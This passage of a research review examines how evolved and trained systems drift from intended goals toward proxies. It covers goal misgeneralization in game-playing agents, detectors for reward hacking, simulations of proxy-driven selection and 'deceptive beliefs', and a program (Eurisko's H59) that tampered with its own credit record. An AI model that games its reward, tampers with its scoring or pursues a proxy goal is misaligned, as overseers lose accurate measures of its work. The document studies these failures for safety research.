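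In another test, the coins directly affected the Ents that picked them up. When the coins were "vitamins" that added energy and made reproduction more likely, the coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations. When they were a weak poison whose supply rose slowly, they lost nearly all their reward value, and 9 of 12 populations survived. All 12 populations given a stronger poison whose supply rose faster died out. Bailey attributes this to the faster rise, but the stronger poison could also explain it.

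A final experiment began with Ents that had never encountered coins and had a coin coefficient close to zero. When ordinary coins appeared, the coefficient stayed near zero for 20,000 seconds. When vitamins appeared instead, it started to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached the maximum at about 15,000. This is good evidence that RULE can respond to the usefulness of an object and does not merely amplify whatever the Ents encounter. However, RULE can only change how much an Ent values things for which the designer has already included a coefficient, as was the case with coins.

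The vitamin populations also illustrate Turney's point that a simple goal serves fitness only in a suitable environment. While their reward for vitamins rose, their reward for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones. If the vitamins had then disappeared, the Ents would have had little incentive to eat, though Bailey did not test this. He does argue that nobody can reliably infer an evolved reward function's purpose from its coefficients.

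### The argument from human evolution

People often use human evolution to argue that artificial intelligence may acquire unintended goals. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors according to their genetic fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless pursue other things, such as good food, love and knowledge, and sometimes give up fitness for them, as when they use contraception.
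3. Developers likewise produce AI systems by selecting for a score, which favours some behaviour over other behaviour without specifying what the system should pursue internally.
4. An AI system selected for a score may therefore pursue something else, and the difference may become visible only when its circumstances or abilities change.

The conclusion is only that this *may* happen. A stronger version is that a large and harmful departure is the normal result once a system becomes capable enough. A single case in which selection produced other goals is some evidence for the modest version. Supporting the stronger one also requires evidence about how often such departures occur and how large they are, which one species cannot provide.

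#### Fitness as a measure of selection strength

Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* challenges the first premise, that evolution steadily shaped the human mind toward the single target of fitness. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and selection can reverse direction. Bacteria, for example, may do better by producing a toxin and its antidote under some conditions and by producing neither under others. A program that learns the board game Go, by contrast, is rewarded for winning throughout training. If human motives are varied because selection kept favouring different things, they are weak evidence about a system whose developers reward one thing from the beginning.

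Defenders of the argument can reply that it requires only that selection sometimes produces abstract drives, and does not depend on a single, constant target. A fear of death or a desire for knowledge, for example, does not prescribe any particular behaviour. For most of history, people had no effective way to eradicate a disease. Once they could mass-produce vaccines and coordinate their use across countries, old motives led them to attempt eradication campaigns for the first time. An AI system with abstract drives could also start to act very differently when new means became available.

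The example also supports Sotala's view. People long ago would have understood the wish to get rid of a disease, even if the methods would have baffled them. The same motives can lead to new actions, and earlier people might have welcomed those actions. The reply therefore supports the possibility of surprising behaviour better than the prediction of a harmful departure.

If shielding works as Ackley and Littman describe for their long run, inherited goals can deteriorate simply because good instincts weaken selection on those goals. Selection does not have to reverse direction, so a constant target would not rule this out.

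#### Human success by evolution's own measure

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. Cannell argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by the standard of genetic fitness. If it had detached humans from that standard, one might expect the archaeological record to contain species that became intelligent, developed technology, and then died out because they stopped reproducing, but he knows of none. He argues that the equivalent outcome for AI would be an extremely good future.

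Cannell acknowledges that observers can exist only where such a failure has not already happened. Humans would therefore find themselves in a successful lineage even if most intelligent species failed. The lack of archaeological examples is better evidence, because humans could have lived on a planet with the ruins of an earlier species. But this lack would be informative only if several species on Earth had reached that level of intelligence, and humans are the only known case.

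The success is also compatible with the second premise. People can leave many descendants because they like sex and care for their children, without caring about the number of copies of their genes. For most of human history, these motives led to much the same behaviour as pursuing genetic fitness would have. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and birth rates in many populations have fallen too low to replace each generation. This decline is recent and may not last, so Cannell's evidence still counts, but it shows why a high score so far cannot establish that a learner pursues the score. The lamp-seeking robots also charged their batteries well until mutation produced the robot that stepped on and off the tile.

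Cannell's measure is still more important to a designer in one respect, because a system's motives matter little if it reliably achieves the intended goal. The disagreement is over whether past success is enough reason to expect this when the system's own goal and the designer's would require different actions.

#### Selection on the learning process

A further objection concerns the third premise. CuriousApe11, in a short forum post, *natural selection vs gradient descent*, points out that natural selection mainly shapes a brain's architecture, its starting parameters and the way it learns. A person's values then develop through experience. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, directly adjusts the parameters of the finished network. Evolution could not correct an adult's values mid-life, whereas a developer can test a network's behaviour and immediately adjust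 the same network. A failure of natural selection might therefore provide little evidence about gradient descent.

The difference weakens the comparison with human evolution, but direct adjustment does not guarantee the right goal. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents were rewarded directly for reaching the coin, and some still learned the wrong goal. Training can correct a wrong goal only when that goal affects behaviour during training, which is a reason to expect unintended goals even without the comparison with evolution.

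The objection is weaker against evolutionary learners like those Ackley and Littman built. Selection acts on an inherited evaluation network, which then guides how the agent learns during its life, much as in animals. These agents are simpler than humans because the network is fixed at birth, so evolution sets the agent's innate goal directly and experience changes only how the agent pursues it.

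## How drift is measured

Experimenters usually track how well a system serves the intended goal with a *reference objective*, a function that represents that goal. For the cleaning robot, it might be the battery charge at the end of a trial, read from a meter that plays no part in the robot's score. If the program used the meter reading to choose parents, the reading would become a proxy too, and selection would favour robots that make the meter read too high.

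The usual reason a program doesn't select on the reference objective directly is that evaluating it takes too much work. For example, an expert may be able to judge 50 individuals in every tenth generation but not every individual in every generation.

### Gap, correlation and covariance

The population of honest, idle and gaming rules shows how three common measures change during the same decline. In the table, the gap is the mean proxy minus the mean goal, and the last column is the covariance between fitness and the goal, divided by mean fitness.

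| Generation | Mean goal | Gap | Correlation of proxy and goal | Covariance with fitness ÷ mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.59 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.92 | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.28 | −0.78 | −0.19 |

The gap between proxy and goal is the easiest measure to plot, but it requires both to be scored on the same scale. If the program awarded twice as many points for the same behaviour, the gap would change even though the rules stayed the same. The gap also grows when scores merely inflate. Here it almost quadrupled by the third generation while the mean goal score was still rising. Plotting the goal score alone is more informative because drift shows up as a fall from an earlier peak, which reaches 0.25 by the fifth generation. If the proxy score falls at the same time, the cause is probably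 something other than selection on the proxy, such as an excessive mutation rate or a change in the environment.

The correlation between proxy and goal among current survivors doesn't need a common scale, but it can fall while selection is still improving the goal, as in the normal population discussed earlier. It is also unreliable in a converged population, where the few remaining differences may be mostly noise. And it doesn't account for how the program turns scores into copies. Suppose that 50 per cent of the rules are idle, 45 per cent honest and 5 per cent gaming, which gives a correlation of 0.38. If the program copies only the top-scoring 5 per cent, every copy will be a gaming rule, and the mean goal will fall from 1.40 to zero in one generation.

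The covariance between fitness and the reference objective would detect this because it uses each rule's expected number of copies. In the example, it is −1.40, which exactly matches the coming fall in the mean goal. By the Price equation, the covariance divided by mean fitness always equals the next change in the mean goal, apart from copying errors. The covariance therefore gives early warning of a fall. In the table, it turns negative in the third generation, when the mean goal is at its highest.

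The warning comes only one generation ahead and is hardest to detect near the turning point. An experimenter would need to score about 100 randomly sampled rules on the reference objective to detect the first generation's rise at twice its standard error, about 27,000 to detect the second generation's tiny rise, and about 60 to detect the third generation's fall. A smaller sample could still show that the covariance had shrunk toward zero, which would justify measuring again soon.

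Copying errors need a separate measurement. The experimenter can score some offspring as well as their parents and average the differences, weighting each parent by its number of copies. The covariance alone would not show the loss of a behaviour that mutation is slowly destroying and selection does not affect.

### Environments that separate the proxy from the goal

A separation test puts a learner in a situation where the proxy and the goal require different actions, then records whether it follows the proxy or the goal. Researchers can run the test on a single stored individual, and it reveals differences that never appear in the training conditions.

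In the best-known tests of this kind, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play simple video games. They adapted the games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one route. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. The coin was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level, but at a random reachable place in the test levels.

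The trained agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, the researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end without the coin. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. The trained agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin probably still had some influence on them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents go for it far more often, and more randomization helped further.

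An agent whose goal was to reach the end wall would also run to the right. To distinguish these two goals, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agents went straight through it in all 114 cases. However, the training method produces a second network component, called the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies. This is a reason to test behaviour as well as the evaluation network in learners that inherit one, such as Ackley and Littman's agents.

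Matthew Barnett proposed the key-and-chest test in 2019. An agent moves through a maze, collects keys, and spends one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward, so the proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is a good strategy. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

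The agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed their reward, although half the keys were useless. Some agents spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to value keys because keys are more common than the reward and usually lead to it. The animals in the earlier experiment on evolved reward functions, which benefit from a reward for drinking, have a similar reason to value water.

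Two maze experiments show how much the result depends on the test's design. In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region of the corner. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly. In the other experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This shows that colour influenced the agent's choice more than shape did, but it counts as a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

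Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how likely an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how likely it is if the agent is following a fixed program with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck after its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. The method requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

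These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as demonstrations that the failure occurs. Later work has studied how it happens and how to prevent it. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network trained to find cheese in such mazes. They identified eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible result and trained it on those. Agents trained this way learned the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random levels, but the method did not always prevent it.

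A separation test measures drift only if the experimenter repeats it on individuals from different generations, and the experimenter must guess which proxy to separate from the goal. An individual that follows the proxy in the test may also still pursue the goal in normal conditions. For example, if the experimenter moves the lamp away from the charger, a robot that steps on and off the lit tile will follow the lamp, but so will a robot that uses the lamp to find the charger and then stays to charge. The test can't distinguish the two, although only the first leaves its battery flat in the original room.

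### Opponents and evaluators that also evolve

If predators and prey evolve together, the predators may catch half the prey in every generation either because both sides are improving at the same rate or because neither is improving. Fitness measured against current opponents cannot distinguish these cases. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

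In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed storing individuals from each generation and later testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors. If today's predators beat prey from all earlier generations, they have probably improved. If they beat recent prey but lose to much older prey, the populations may be cycling through the same strategies. Prey might evolve to flee left, then right, then left again, while the predators adapt to the current direction and lose the ability to catch prey that flee the other way.

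In *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* (1998), Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tested the best robots of each generation against the best opponents from every generation. They found that competing populations often cycle through strategies instead of steadily improving. They argue that this can be a good response to selection, because a simple strategy that is easy to change may do better against current opponents than a complex strategy that works against many.

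The same method works when a learner's evaluator changes. Suppose a learner scores 60 in January and its successor scores 60 in June, but the evaluator was updated in between. The January evaluator gives the June learner 75, and the June evaluator gives the January learner 45. The learner has therefore gained 15 points under either evaluator, and the evaluator has become stricter by the same amount. If the January evaluator had given the June learner 40, the evaluators would rank the two learners in opposite orders, and only a separate reference objective could show which learner is better.

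A learner can outscore all its ancestors and still have drifted. A robot that steps on and off the lit tile earns far more points than any of its ancestors, although many of them kept their batteries full. Stored ancestors are still useful because an experimenter who suspects a problem in the thousandth generation can measure the battery charge of robots from the tenth. But they represent only strategies that have already appeared, so testing against them cannot show how a learner would do against a new kind of opponent.

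### Runs without selection and inspection of rules

An experimenter can use the controls described earlier to check whether selection on the proxy caused a fall in the reference objective. Choosing parents at random shows how much of the change comes from mutation and chance, and freezing the learner shows what happens without any breeding.

Kovacs and Kerber (2004), in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, showed that researchers can easily credit selection with a result it did not produce. They generated a random set of rules for XCS, a classifier system that bases fitness on accurate predictions, and switched off the genetic algorithm. The system still updated each rule's prediction and fitness, so it could learn which rules were accurate but could not evolve better ones.

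One study compared classifier systems with and without breeding on the multiplexer problem. On the 6-bit version, which has two address bits and four data bits, the usual 400 rules reached 100 per cent accuracy without breeding, and did so sooner than the full system, on average over 100 runs. On the 11-bit version, 800 random rules reached about 86 per cent and 3,200 reached about 98 per cent, while the full system reached 100 per cent with 800. Many papers had tested classifier systems on the 6-bit problem, and some had taken high accuracy as evidence of effective genetic search.

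Kovacs and Kerber were not certain why the random rules were faster at first, but they suggested that the full system may delete overgeneral rules too early. Such a rule can still give the right answer for most of the inputs it matches, which helps until a better rule is available.

The full system and the random population differed in their rules in a way that their accuracy did not show. For the 6-bit problem, the ideal XCS population contains 16 rules, each as general as it can be without making errors. The full system eventually found all 16, but the random population contained only about 20 per cent of them, as expected by chance. Each ideal rule specifies three bits, leaves three as wildcards, and has one of two actions. At the experiment's 30 per cent wildcard rate, a random rule matches a particular ideal rule with probability 0.35³ × 0.3³ × 0.5, or about 0.0006, so a population of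 400 has about a 21 per cent chance of containing it. The same calculation for 800 rules on the 11-bit problem gives only about 0.5 per cent.

This measure requires the experimenter to work out the ideal rules in advance, and it takes a lot of computation. Some problems also have several equally good sets of rules. Where the measure is impractical, Kovacs and Kerber suggest tracking the number of distinct rules and their average generality, since fewer and more general rules indicate that the genetic search is working. That may be reasonable for XCS, but the same signs can accompany drift in a strength-based system. When "always vacuum" displaces the robot's correct rules, the rules also become fewer and more general.

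For a small rule set, an inspector can list every input that a rule matches and check whether its action is right in each case. This would immediately expose the rule "always vacuum". Checking the rules this way would not have been enough to catch Eurisko's H59, which tampered with the credit record as it ran. Inspection also becomes less useful when the effect of rules depends on their order or when many numbers jointly determine a controller's behaviour.

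### Automated detectors

Automated detectors look for signs of a flawed proxy during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors for agents that learn from reward and tested them on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The January 2026 revision, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, calls the method the Evaluator Stress Test and extends it to language models. A stress test changes something that should not affect quality, such as an answer's formatting, and checks whether the evaluator's score changes.

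Two of the original detectors resemble the measures described above. One compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with the typical ratio in normal episodes. The other calculates the correlation between the two rewards over 50 time steps and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below the expected level. Unlike the correlation among survivors, this one compares time steps within an episode, so it can work even with only one learner. The remaining four detect unusual reward patterns, unusual action sequences, impossibly high or low scores, and tampering with the reward calculation.

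Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes, and the system achieved 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall on this set. About one alarm in five was therefore false, and the system missed about one case of reward hacking in five. The share of alarms that are false could be much higher in practice, because hacking may be rarer than in the labelled set. If 20 per cent of the labelled episodes contained hacking, the precision and recall imply that the system raised a false alarm in about 5.6 per cent of episodes without hacking. At the same error rates, only about one alarm in eight would be correct in a training run where 1 per cent of episodes contain hacking.

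The experts did not label the other 13,091 episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted one of these as hacking if at least three of their six detectors flagged it, which they acknowledge is circular. The larger set can therefore show where the detectors raise alarms, but not whether the alarms are correct. The team also chose the detection thresholds on the labelled set, using cross-validation to limit the resulting bias.

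A panel of three researchers and two industry practitioners defined the true rewards over three rounds of discussion, requiring at least 80 per cent agreement. For simulated walking robots, the true objective was energy efficiency. A designer who cared more about speed or stability would classify the same episode differently. A detector that learns what is normal from early training also cannot identify a fault that was present from the start.

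### Checking a search proxy on held-out cases

Researchers can check a proxy used to evolve programs on cases where the true answer is known. In *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrite programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training, on each person in a dataset. Real data can show a person's outcome with the treatment or without it, but not both. The test datasets include simulated values for both outcomes, so the researchers can calculate each program's true error.

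Wang and colleagues scored programs by their true error in some runs of the search and by a proxy that needs only observable data in others. The proxy uses statistical models to predict each person's missing outcome, corrects the predictions using the observed outcome, and scores programs partly by how closely they match the corrected predictions. Each run lasted up to 100 rounds. The researchers then measured the final program's true error on versions of the dataset that the search had not used, so a program could not do well merely by fitting the search data.

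The table shows results for three datasets. It gives the errors for the effect on individuals, where lower is better, and the correlation between the proxy score and the true score of the final programs.

| Dataset | Correlation | Best standard method | Mean error, true score | Mean error, proxy | Proxy runs that beat the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (infant health) | 0.97 | 2.41 | 1.39 | 1.63 | 83% |
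| LaLonde (job training) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 67% |
| ACIC 2016 (competition data) | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 2.04 | 0% |

Higher correlations were associated with better results, but a positive correlation did not guarantee a good result. On the ACIC 2016 data, even the best program from a proxy run had an error of 1.50, worse than the standard method. On the infant health data, the best program from a proxy run had an error of 1.03, lower than the 1.22 of the best program selected on its true error. But proxy runs were worse on average and their results varied much more, so reporting only the best program would have made the proxy look better than it was.

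The correlations are also uncertain because they come from few runs. The main experiment produced 48 programs with the proxy, 12 for each of four datasets. With 12 independent runs, a measured correlation of 0.50 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. With only four runs, even a measured correlation of 0.97 would be compatible with a true correlation as low as 0.13. One part of the proxy had a correlation of 0.99 with the truth on the fourth dataset, but this figure came from repeated checks during the search, and successive programs from one run are not independent.

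Inspecting programs like these is of limited help. The initial programs had a median length of 54 lines, compared with 104 for those selected by true error and about 120 for those selected by the proxy. Three language models agreed on the broad type of method in 84 of the 96 programs selected by true error, but on the most similar published method in only 42.

The poor results on the ACIC 2016 data show that the proxy was inadequate, but not that the programs drifted. The results compare the final programs with a standard method, whereas measuring drift requires comparing them with earlier programs from the same run. The software saves its progress every five rounds, so scoring the saved programs on the held-out data would show whether the true error fell and then rose while the proxy score kept improving.

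## Simulated populations with a known link between proxy and goal

A *controlled proxy* is a proxy whose relation to the reference objective the experimenter can set. In the job-training data, the proxy happened to have a correlation of 0.77 with the truth. In a simulated population, the experimenter can set the correlation to 0.77, 0.2 or zero and keep everything else the same. The experimenter can also calculate the reference objective for every individual in every generation, with very little computation and without letting it influence selection.

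The honest, idle and gaming rules were a small example. Larger simulations add chance, mutation and changing behaviour, but their results still depend on the link the experimenter assumed between proxy and goal. They can show which assumptions produce drift and how quickly, but they can't show whether those assumptions hold in a real system.

### Braganza's goal angle

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, simulates professions in which people compete on a proxy. Scientists, for example, compete on publications, while the goal is true and relevant research. Each of 100 agents has a practice, meaning a learned way of working, and an amount of effort *e*. The practice is an angle θ, which is zero if the agent works purely for the proxy. The *goal angle* γ is the angle between the proxy and the goal. An agent's proxy output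 and goal output are

$$V^p=e\cos\theta,\qquad V^g=e\cos(\gamma-\theta)$$

Braganza calls cos γ the information in the proxy. It equals the goal output from one unit of effort by an agent that works purely for the proxy. This is 1 when γ is zero, about 0.71 at 45° and zero at 90°. Beyond 90°, working purely for the proxy damages the goal. (The earlier version, Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, mistakenly gave 0.5 for 45°.)

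The goal angle differs from the correlation between proxy and goal. If all agents share one practice halfway between the two, those who work harder produce more of both, so proxy and goal are perfectly correlated, even at a goal angle of 90°, where a purely proxy-oriented practice would contribute nothing to the goal. The correlation describes only the practices agents currently use, whereas the goal angle also covers practices that selection has yet to favour.

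Competition *c* is the share of agents who count as losers. At *c* = 0.9, only the top tenth by proxy output are winners. Each agent adjusts its effort to maximize

$$U=g\,V^g+P(V^p-S)-e^2/t$$

Here *S* is the proxy output that separates winners from losers, *t* is the agent's talent, and *g* is the strength of its intrinsic motivation to serve the goal. The function *P* comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. It weights a shortfall from *S* 2.25 times as heavily as an equal surplus.

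After the agents choose their effort, each loser has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the profession. A randomly chosen winner trains the replacement, who copies the winner's angle with a random error of about 2°. On average, this replaces one agent per step at *c* = 0.1 and nine at *c* = 0.9. The goal does not directly affect who leaves or who trains a replacement.

### Drift toward the proxy, and where it stops

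Braganza first ran the model with a goal angle of 45° and no intrinsic motivation. The agents started at random angles between proxy and goal, so their average angle was 22.5°. The average then moved toward the proxy, faster when competition was more intense. After 100 steps, both proxy and goal output were highest at a competition level of about 0.6. Agents had little reason to work when competition was weaker, and when it was stronger many gave up because the threshold was out of reach, especially those whose practices favoured the goal. Some talented agents were losing even though they contributed more to the goal than many winners.

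At a goal angle of 45°, drift toward the proxy can do only limited damage. The starting population produces an average of 0.90 units of goal output per unit of effort, and a fully proxy-oriented population produces 0.71. The extra effort that competition encourages can outweigh this loss. At 90°, goal output per unit of effort falls from 0.64 to zero.

The 2019 version reports runs of 10,000 steps in which agents also had intrinsic motivation to serve the goal (*g* = 1). The average angle again moved toward the proxy but stopped short of it, at about the same point at every level of competition. Competition affected only how soon the population reached that point. The published version reports the same pattern. In an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath, where researchers had no motivation to serve the goal, practices became fully proxy-oriented.

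A simplified calculation suggests why motivation stops the drift. Suppose that an extra unit of proxy output is always worth *k* to an agent, which ignores the threshold and the curve of *P*. The practice that would suit the agent best then has an angle φ given by

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{g\sin\gamma}{k+g\cos\gamma}$$

An agent with some other angle θ chooses an effort proportional to cos(θ − φ), because it works hardest when its practice matches its mix of motives. Its proxy output is this effort times cos θ. This output is largest at θ = φ/2, so selection on the proxy favours a practice halfway between the proxy and the agent's preferred practice. If *g* and *k* are equal and the goal angle is 45°, the agent prefers 22.5° and selection favours about 11°. Without intrinsic motivation, both angles are zero.

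This formula includes neither the intensity of competition nor the rate of replacement, which is consistent with the simulations. It also fits Braganza's finding that agents who could choose their practice as well as their effort settled at an angle about twice as large as under selection alone, matching the ratio of φ to φ/2.

Braganza calls the outcome lock-in, because agents know and value the goal but competition keeps the population near the proxy. Only a better proxy or stronger motivation changes where the population ends up. Less competition just delays the drift, although it can increase effort. In the long runs of the 2019 version, the best level of competition was about 0.2. The case without intrinsic motivation is the relevant one for simple rules, which have no motives.

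### Eicher's simulation of tested beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of AI models that developers test and then use as the basis for new ones. Each model is a set of beliefs. Each belief *b* has a signal *a*(*b*), which is how good it looks on a test, and a value *v*(*b*), which is how good its effect on the world is. These two numbers are a very simplified description of a belief, but they let the experimenter set the link between test and goal exactly.

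The test is a set of questions, each of which activates some of the beliefs. If *A*(*b*,*q*) is how strongly question *q* activates belief *b*, an AI model *m* has the fitness

$$F(m,Q)=\frac{1}{|Q_m|}\sum_{q\in Q_m}\sum_{b\in m}\frac{A(b,q)}{A_{\text{tot}}(m,q)}\,a(b)$$

where *Q*ₘ contains the questions that activate at least one of its beliefs, and *A*tot is the total activation. Suppose that one question activates two beliefs equally, with signals of 0.9 and −0.6, and another activates a single belief with a signal of 0.3. The questions score 0.15 and 0.3, so the fitness is 0.225. The beliefs' values do not affect it.

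Each AI model's chance of becoming a parent is then proportional to exp(β*F*), where *F* is its fitness and β is the selection pressure. At β = 15, a model whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's is about 4.5 times as likely to become a parent. In the simplest runs, offspring are exact copies of their parents.

Eicher drew each belief's signal and value from a bivariate normal distribution and varied their correlation ρ from 0 to 1, with 50 runs per setting. As ρ increased, average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40, but average final fitness stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. It was therefore impossible to tell from fitness alone whether signal and value were uncorrelated or perfectly correlated.

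As in the normal population, the goal rises in proportion to the correlation. Selection raises the average signal to about 0.4 and the average true value to about ρ times that. These runs therefore show how much smaller the gain is with a poor test, but they don't show drift. Increasing the selection pressure mainly made the population settle sooner. The average final value was between 0.17 and 0.23 at every pressure tested.

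### The deceptive-belief ratio

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. The word does not imply any intention. The *deceptive-belief ratio* is the share of such beliefs in the population, and its expected starting value under the normal distribution is

$$R=\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25 per cent at a correlation of zero, 17 per cent at 0.5, 10 per cent at 0.8 and none at 1.

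When signal and true value were uncorrelated, the deceptive-belief ratio ended at about 35 per cent, but average true value stayed close to zero. Selection removed beliefs with negative signals, half of which had positive true values and half negative. Deceptive beliefs therefore became more common, but so did beliefs with both a positive signal and a positive true value. A rise in the deceptive-belief ratio does not by itself mean that the population has become more harmful.

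In the next set of runs, beliefs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 in both value and signal. Deceptive beliefs had the same average signal but an average value of −0.7. Neutral beliefs had an average value of 0.1 and an average signal of 0.2. The final deceptive-belief ratio was 32 per cent when the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, and 55 per cent when it supplied half. Eicher describes the rise from a low starting proportion as troubling.

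These percentages measure different things, because a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative. Suppose that signal and value vary independently within each cluster, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.5. Then 26 to 28 per cent of neutral beliefs count as deceptive before any selection. If neutral beliefs make up between 45 and 60 per cent of the initial pool, they add 12 to 17 percentage points to the starting ratio. More than half of the apparent rise from 10 to 32 per cent would therefore have been present from the start, mostly as beliefs with only slightly negative values. With half the pool in the deceptive cluster, the same assumptions give a starting ratio of 50 to 56 per cent, so there may have been no rise. Comparing the ratios in the first and last generations would show whether there was one.

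### Mutation and changing tests

When Eicher allowed mutation, offspring could replace some inherited beliefs with others from the full pool. At the highest selection pressure in these runs, mutation raised average fitness from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, selection can build better-scoring sets of beliefs over many generations instead of being limited to the sets present at the start.

The evidence is weak for Eicher's conclusion that mutation helps selection to support deceptive beliefs. With mutation, average true value fell from −0.058 at the lowest selection pressure to −0.083 at the highest. If these runs varied about as much as the three-cluster runs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.025, as large as the difference. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, so neither had a selective advantage in the test.

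The last experiments changed the test during the run. A dynamic test added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, and an improving evaluator gradually increased the correlation between signal and value. The table shows the differences from a baseline with a fixed test and no mutation.

| Change | Fitness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic test | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
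| Dynamic test, improving evaluator and mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

The improving evaluator also lowered the deceptive-belief ratio by 4.4 percentage points, and the combination lowered it by 8.7. Eicher concludes that the combination significantly improved fitness, true value and the deceptive-belief ratio. The results support this only for the last two, since fitness was essentially unchanged.

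Eicher also describes the fall in fitness under the improving evaluator as a sacrifice, but it may reflect stricter scoring rather than worse performance. Scoring both final populations with the same test, as in the example of the January and June evaluators, would distinguish between these explanations.

Eicher attributes the combined result to synergy among all three changes but did not test them in pairs. A simpler possibility is that mutation and the improving evaluator are enough. Without mutation, a population soon loses most of its variation, which leaves little for a better evaluator to select from.

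### Selection between a task and a rule

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses an entire training environment as the controlled proxy. In this environment, an agent must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, when a user asks an assistant to share a document, the assistant can send it or withhold it.

A *lineage* is a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all copies face the same situation. A share *f* takes the task action, and the rest take the other action. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies, and the others leave none.

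Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of a reward, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If *p* is the probability that the environment rewards the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$G(f)=\log m+p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f)$$

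Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = *p*, so the fastest-growing lineage sends 80 per cent of its copies to the task. Each copy then earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Brennan and colleagues call the growth that any other division loses its growth regret:

$$D(p\,\|\,f)=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Sending 90 per cent of copies to the task gives a regret of about 0.044 per generation, so after 100 generations that lineage is about 1 per cent as large as one that matches the environment. Sending every copy to the task gives infinite regret.

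Matching is best only because all copies share the same luck. If the environment rewarded the task or conduct separately for each copy, sending every copy to the task would be best. If the copies share their luck in half of the generations, it is best to send 88 per cent of them to the task.

Brennan and colleagues use human rewards as their reference objective. Their proxy is the reward given in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only task completion. The two agree when humans always reward completing the task, but when humans never do, the sandbox rewards exactly the wrong action.

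### Three policies and the reversal of learned conduct

Brennan and colleagues compared three policies in an environment with 144 situations, which differ in how valuable the task is and how much the rule matters. In 60 of them, humans never reward the task. The regret figures below are for the human environment.

| Policy | Share of copies taking the task action | Growth regret |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only | All | Infinite |
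| Fixed linear | Rises with the task's value and falls with the rule's importance, using fixed weights | 0.074 |
| Learned | Follows how often the environment has rewarded the task in this situation | 0.005 after 20,000 generations |

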